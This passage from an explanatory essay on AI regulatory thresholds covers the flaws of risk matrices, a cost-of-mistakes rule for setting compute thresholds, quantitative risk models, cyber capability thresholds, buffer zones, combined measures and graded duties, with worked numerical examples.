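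A two-by-two matrix might score probability and severity from 0 to 1, with a cut-point at 0.5 on each. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "medium" if one is above and "high" if both are. A hazard with probability and severity both at 0.45 has an expected harm of 0.20 and is rated low. Another with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, though its expected harm is only 0.06.

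The result is worse when likely hazards tend to be mild and unlikely ones severe. Suppose every hazard's probability and severity add up to 0.75. The low-rated hazards then have expected harms between 0.125 and 0.141, while every medium-rated hazard has an expected harm below 0.125. The matrix ranks every low-medium pair in the wrong order, so a manager would do better by tossing a coin than by using such a matrix, which Cox called "worse than useless".

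This matters for AI because small misuses are common and catastrophes, if they happen, will be rare. Caputo and colleagues nevertheless recommend risk matrices for AI tiers. In their illustration, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but if those chances were 95 and 5 percent, both might be unacceptable. They want each category to correspond to numbers, which would help. But a regulator who has the numbers can multiply likelihood by severity and rank the risks directly, without a matrix.

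Multiplying probability by deaths makes a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths equal to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, and some regulators reject that. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the Dutch nuclear industry limits the chance of an accident that kills 10 people to 1 in 100,000 a year. For 100 deaths, the limit is 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times stricter for ten times as many deaths. A formula can include this aversion to large accidents without using a grid.

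### Setting the line by the cost of mistakes

Suppose a regulator has to decide whether to flag a model, which means requiring safeguards for it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. If the regulator flags a harmless model, the false alarm costs *F*. If the regulator clears a dangerous one, the miss costs *M*. The expected cost of flagging the model is (1 − p) × F, and the expected cost of clearing it is p × M. Flagging is cheaper when

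p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If flagging a safe model and missing a dangerous one are equally harmful, the regulator should flag models that are more likely than not to be dangerous. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the regulator should flag any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The harm from a miss, *M*, should include only harm that the safeguards would prevent, because the rest would happen either way.

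The rule can also show how much worse a developer considers a miss than a false alarm. A developer that applies safeguards unless it is 95 percent sure a model is below a dangerous level treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, observes that some people tolerate false alarms more readily than others. Two people could therefore agree on how dangerous every model is and still want different thresholds.

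To turn the probability into a compute threshold, a regulator needs a curve that relates compute to danger. No such curve exists, so the one used here is invented. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Suppose the log-odds of danger rise by 3 for each order of magnitude of compute, which multiplies the odds by about 20, and that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP has an even chance of being dangerous. Then

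log-odds of danger = 3 × (log₁₀ C − 27)

where *C* is training compute. At the best threshold the odds equal F / M, so

log₁₀ C = 27 − ln(M / F) / 3

The table applies this to four cost ratios and counts how many of the twelve models sorted earlier would be above each line.

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flag if the chance of danger exceeds | Threshold (FLOP) | Models above |
|---|---|---|---|
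| Equal | 50% | 10²⁷ | 0 |
| 9 times | 10% | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 99 times | 1% | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 8 |

On this curve, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would be right if a miss were about 400 times as bad as a false alarm, and California's 10²⁶ would be right if it were about 20 times as bad. The real ratios could be very different, but legislators who move a threshold by a factor of ten are implicitly changing their view of how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, their view of the danger, or both.

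The threshold also depends heavily on how well compute predicts danger. If the log-odds of danger rose by 1.5 per order of magnitude of compute instead of 3, the threshold for a ratio of 99 would be 8.6 × 10²³, about 34 times lower. The chance of danger would fall more slowly as compute decreased, so it would reach 1 percent only at a much lower level of compute.

### What nobody knows about AI

The regulator in the invented case knew the curve, *F* and *M*. Real regulators have rough figures for part of *F*, such as The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs, but not for what people lose when a useful model arrives late. *M* is harder still to estimate, because no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these rules are meant to prevent. Without such cases, nobody can fit a curve for the probability of danger, as doctors can for the risk of stroke at a given blood pressure.

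Developers' frameworks generally don't quantify how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no acceptable probability for it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) found that definitions of intolerable risk were still largely in words or based on capabilities.

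Many developers also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that they choose different baselines. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if each company includes the models it expects from competitors in its baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

Industries with better data than AI have not agreed on one level of acceptable risk. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. This 100,000-fold range suggests that better estimates alone wouldn't settle where to put AI thresholds.

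Koessler and colleagues propose using risk estimates indirectly for now, to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an AI capability could lead to harm and set the threshold at the level where the risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions would rely on capability tests, which are less uncertain than risk estimates. This approach helps because people must state an acceptable risk before they know how a particular model scores, but companies could still skew the estimates to get the threshold they want. The paper suggests having separate assessors estimate separate steps, such as acquiring a biological agent or releasing it, so that none of them can easily manipulate the overall risk estimate.

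*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out six steps for producing such estimates and applies them to cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues build on that work to propose minimum thresholds for all companies in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. They also adjust for who can use the model, because releasing its parameters openly creates more risk to the public than limiting access to vetted customers.

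Their central estimates imply that a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm from a model capable of full network attacks below $1 billion a year. But the researchers assumed the figures for how much AI helps attackers and how well restricted access works, and they offer them as an illustration. They found the evidence too limited to support any number for biological weapons.

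Their lowest cyber threshold therefore applies once a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it doesn't depend on the cost estimates. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Anterola and colleagues argue that the change from zero to some successes is a real transition and easier to defend than a figure such as 5 percent.

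All-or-nothing scoring again makes a gradual improvement look sudden. The transition looks less sharp when measured in steps completed. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished but averaged 16 steps, while GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22.

The proposed rule also has a statistical flaw. To stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, it requires the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. But the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once (about 0.3 percent for one success in ten), so a single success would still trigger the threshold. The rule can also err in the other direction, because a model that truly succeeds 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of failing all ten attempts. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1 percent would prevent one success in ten from triggering the rule, but someone would then have to justify the 1 percent.

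### The case for bright lines

A bright line is a single number that decides whether a duty applies. Its main advantage is certainty. Heim and Koessler argue that easily measured quantities generally make it easier for companies to know which rules they have to follow, and they contrast two EU laws. The Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The EU's data protection law instead requires an assessment from organisations that process data "on a large scale", and member states have chosen different thresholds for that phrase.

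A compute threshold also gives developers advance notice, so they can budget for the tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a risk threshold be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. A compute total can meet that standard more easily than OpenAI's description of Critical cyber capability.

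A bright line will leave some harmless models above it and some dangerous ones below it. Under the cost rule, it is a good choice when *F* is small, because the regulator can then set it low and accept many false alarms. *F* is small for notification but not for a ban on release, so a ban based on compute alone would be hard to defend. Heim and Koessler likewise advise that, other things being equal, stricter duties should have higher thresholds.

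### Buffer zones and combined measures

Near a threshold, a regulator can often reduce the chance of a mistake by gathering more evidence. Suppose unneeded safeguards cause a loss of 10 units, clearing a dangerous model causes a loss of 990, and running a test that is always right causes a loss of 1. The threshold is then a 1 percent chance that the model is dangerous. For a model exactly on it, flagging and clearing both have an expected loss of 9.9, so testing first lowers the expected loss by 8.9, to 1.

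Testing has a lower expected loss than clearing the model if p × 990 is more than 1, which means p is above about 0.1 percent. It has a lower expected loss than flagging the model if (1 − p) × 10 is more than 1, which means p is below 90 percent. On the invented curve, testing is best from 5.0 × 10²⁴ to 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If testing carried a loss of 5 units, this range would shrink to between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 9.9 units it would disappear. Real tests make mistakes, which also narrows the range.

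The EU already has something like the upper part of a buffer zone, because developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can contest their model's classification. Developers of models below that threshold have no routine duty to test for systemic risk. A buffer on both sides would also cover models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Other industries also use two lines. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note that critics find this standard vague and think it can stifle innovation.

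A regulator can also combine compute with other measures. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) suggests that thresholds based on both compute and test results might work better than thresholds based on either alone. Heim and Koessler mention pairing compute with the number of users, which would catch the most widely used models.

How measures are combined matters as much as the choice of measures. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and each of two independent measures catches 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20 percent of the harmless ones.

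| Rule | Dangerous models missed, on average | Harmless models flagged, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 1.0 | 198 |
| Flag if both measures are above their lines | 1.9 | 40 |
| Flag if either measure is above its line | 0.1 | 356 |

Switching from "both" to "either" catches 1.8 more dangerous models and adds 317 false alarms. The switch is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 176 times as bad as a false alarm. California's SB 1047 ended up with a "both" rule for compute and cost. The EU's system is closer to an "either" rule, because the Commission can designate a model that is below the compute threshold.

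Setting a separate cut-point for each measure also brings back the problem with risk matrices. A model just below both cut-points is not classed as dangerous, although it may be more dangerous than one that is far above one cut-point and near the bottom of the other scale. A regulator with enough data could avoid this by using all the measures to estimate one probability and applying a single cut-point to it.

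### Graded duties and scheduled revision

Duties can also increase with the measurement instead of all starting at one cut-point. Suppose a law required 100 hours of testing for each doubling of compute above 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would need about 96 hours, Pangu Ultra 114 and Grok 4 664. If an estimate were wrong by a factor of two, the duty would be wrong by 100 hours, whereas with a single cut-point the same error could impose every duty or remove them all. Developers would also gain little by stopping just below any particular value, so fewer would probably do so.

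Duties such as notification can't increase gradually, but a legislature can attach different duties to different cut-points. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, proposes tiers based on a combination of a system's properties. Lower tiers might require registration before training, while higher ones would require advance approval of a safety plan. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of cyber thresholds that runs from helping with multi-step attacks, through finding flaws independently, to breaking into well-defended systems without human help.

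The cost rule supports this approach. In the example where a miss costs 990 units, a duty that costs 10 should start at 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but one that costs 110 should start at 1.9 × 10²⁶, assuming both prevent the same harm. But every extra line needs its own justification and creates another place where a small error can change a model's class. More steps also make the scheme harder for a small company to follow.

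Any of these designs will need revision as the facts change. If developers need only a third as much compute each year to produce the same ability, the point of even odds in the invented case and the best threshold both fall by two-thirds a year. After three years, the threshold should have dropped from 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁴. Evidence that models were safer than expected would raise it again.

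*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes raising the compute threshold over time for a different reason, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The cost rule supports raising the threshold only if the models that leave the class have become less dangerous, or if reviewing them has become much more expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a 12-month threshold to define frontier AI, and notes that a slowdown in general capability could leave very few systems in scope.

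Frequent revision reduces the certainty that makes bright-line thresholds attractive. Heim and Koessler thought the US government should consider whether to update its compute threshold at least every couple of months, but a large training run can last longer than that. A regulator could review the evidence that often but change the threshold only once a year, and apply each change only to runs that start at least six months later. If it also published the probabilities and costs it had assumed, it could check them against test results and reported incidents at the next review.
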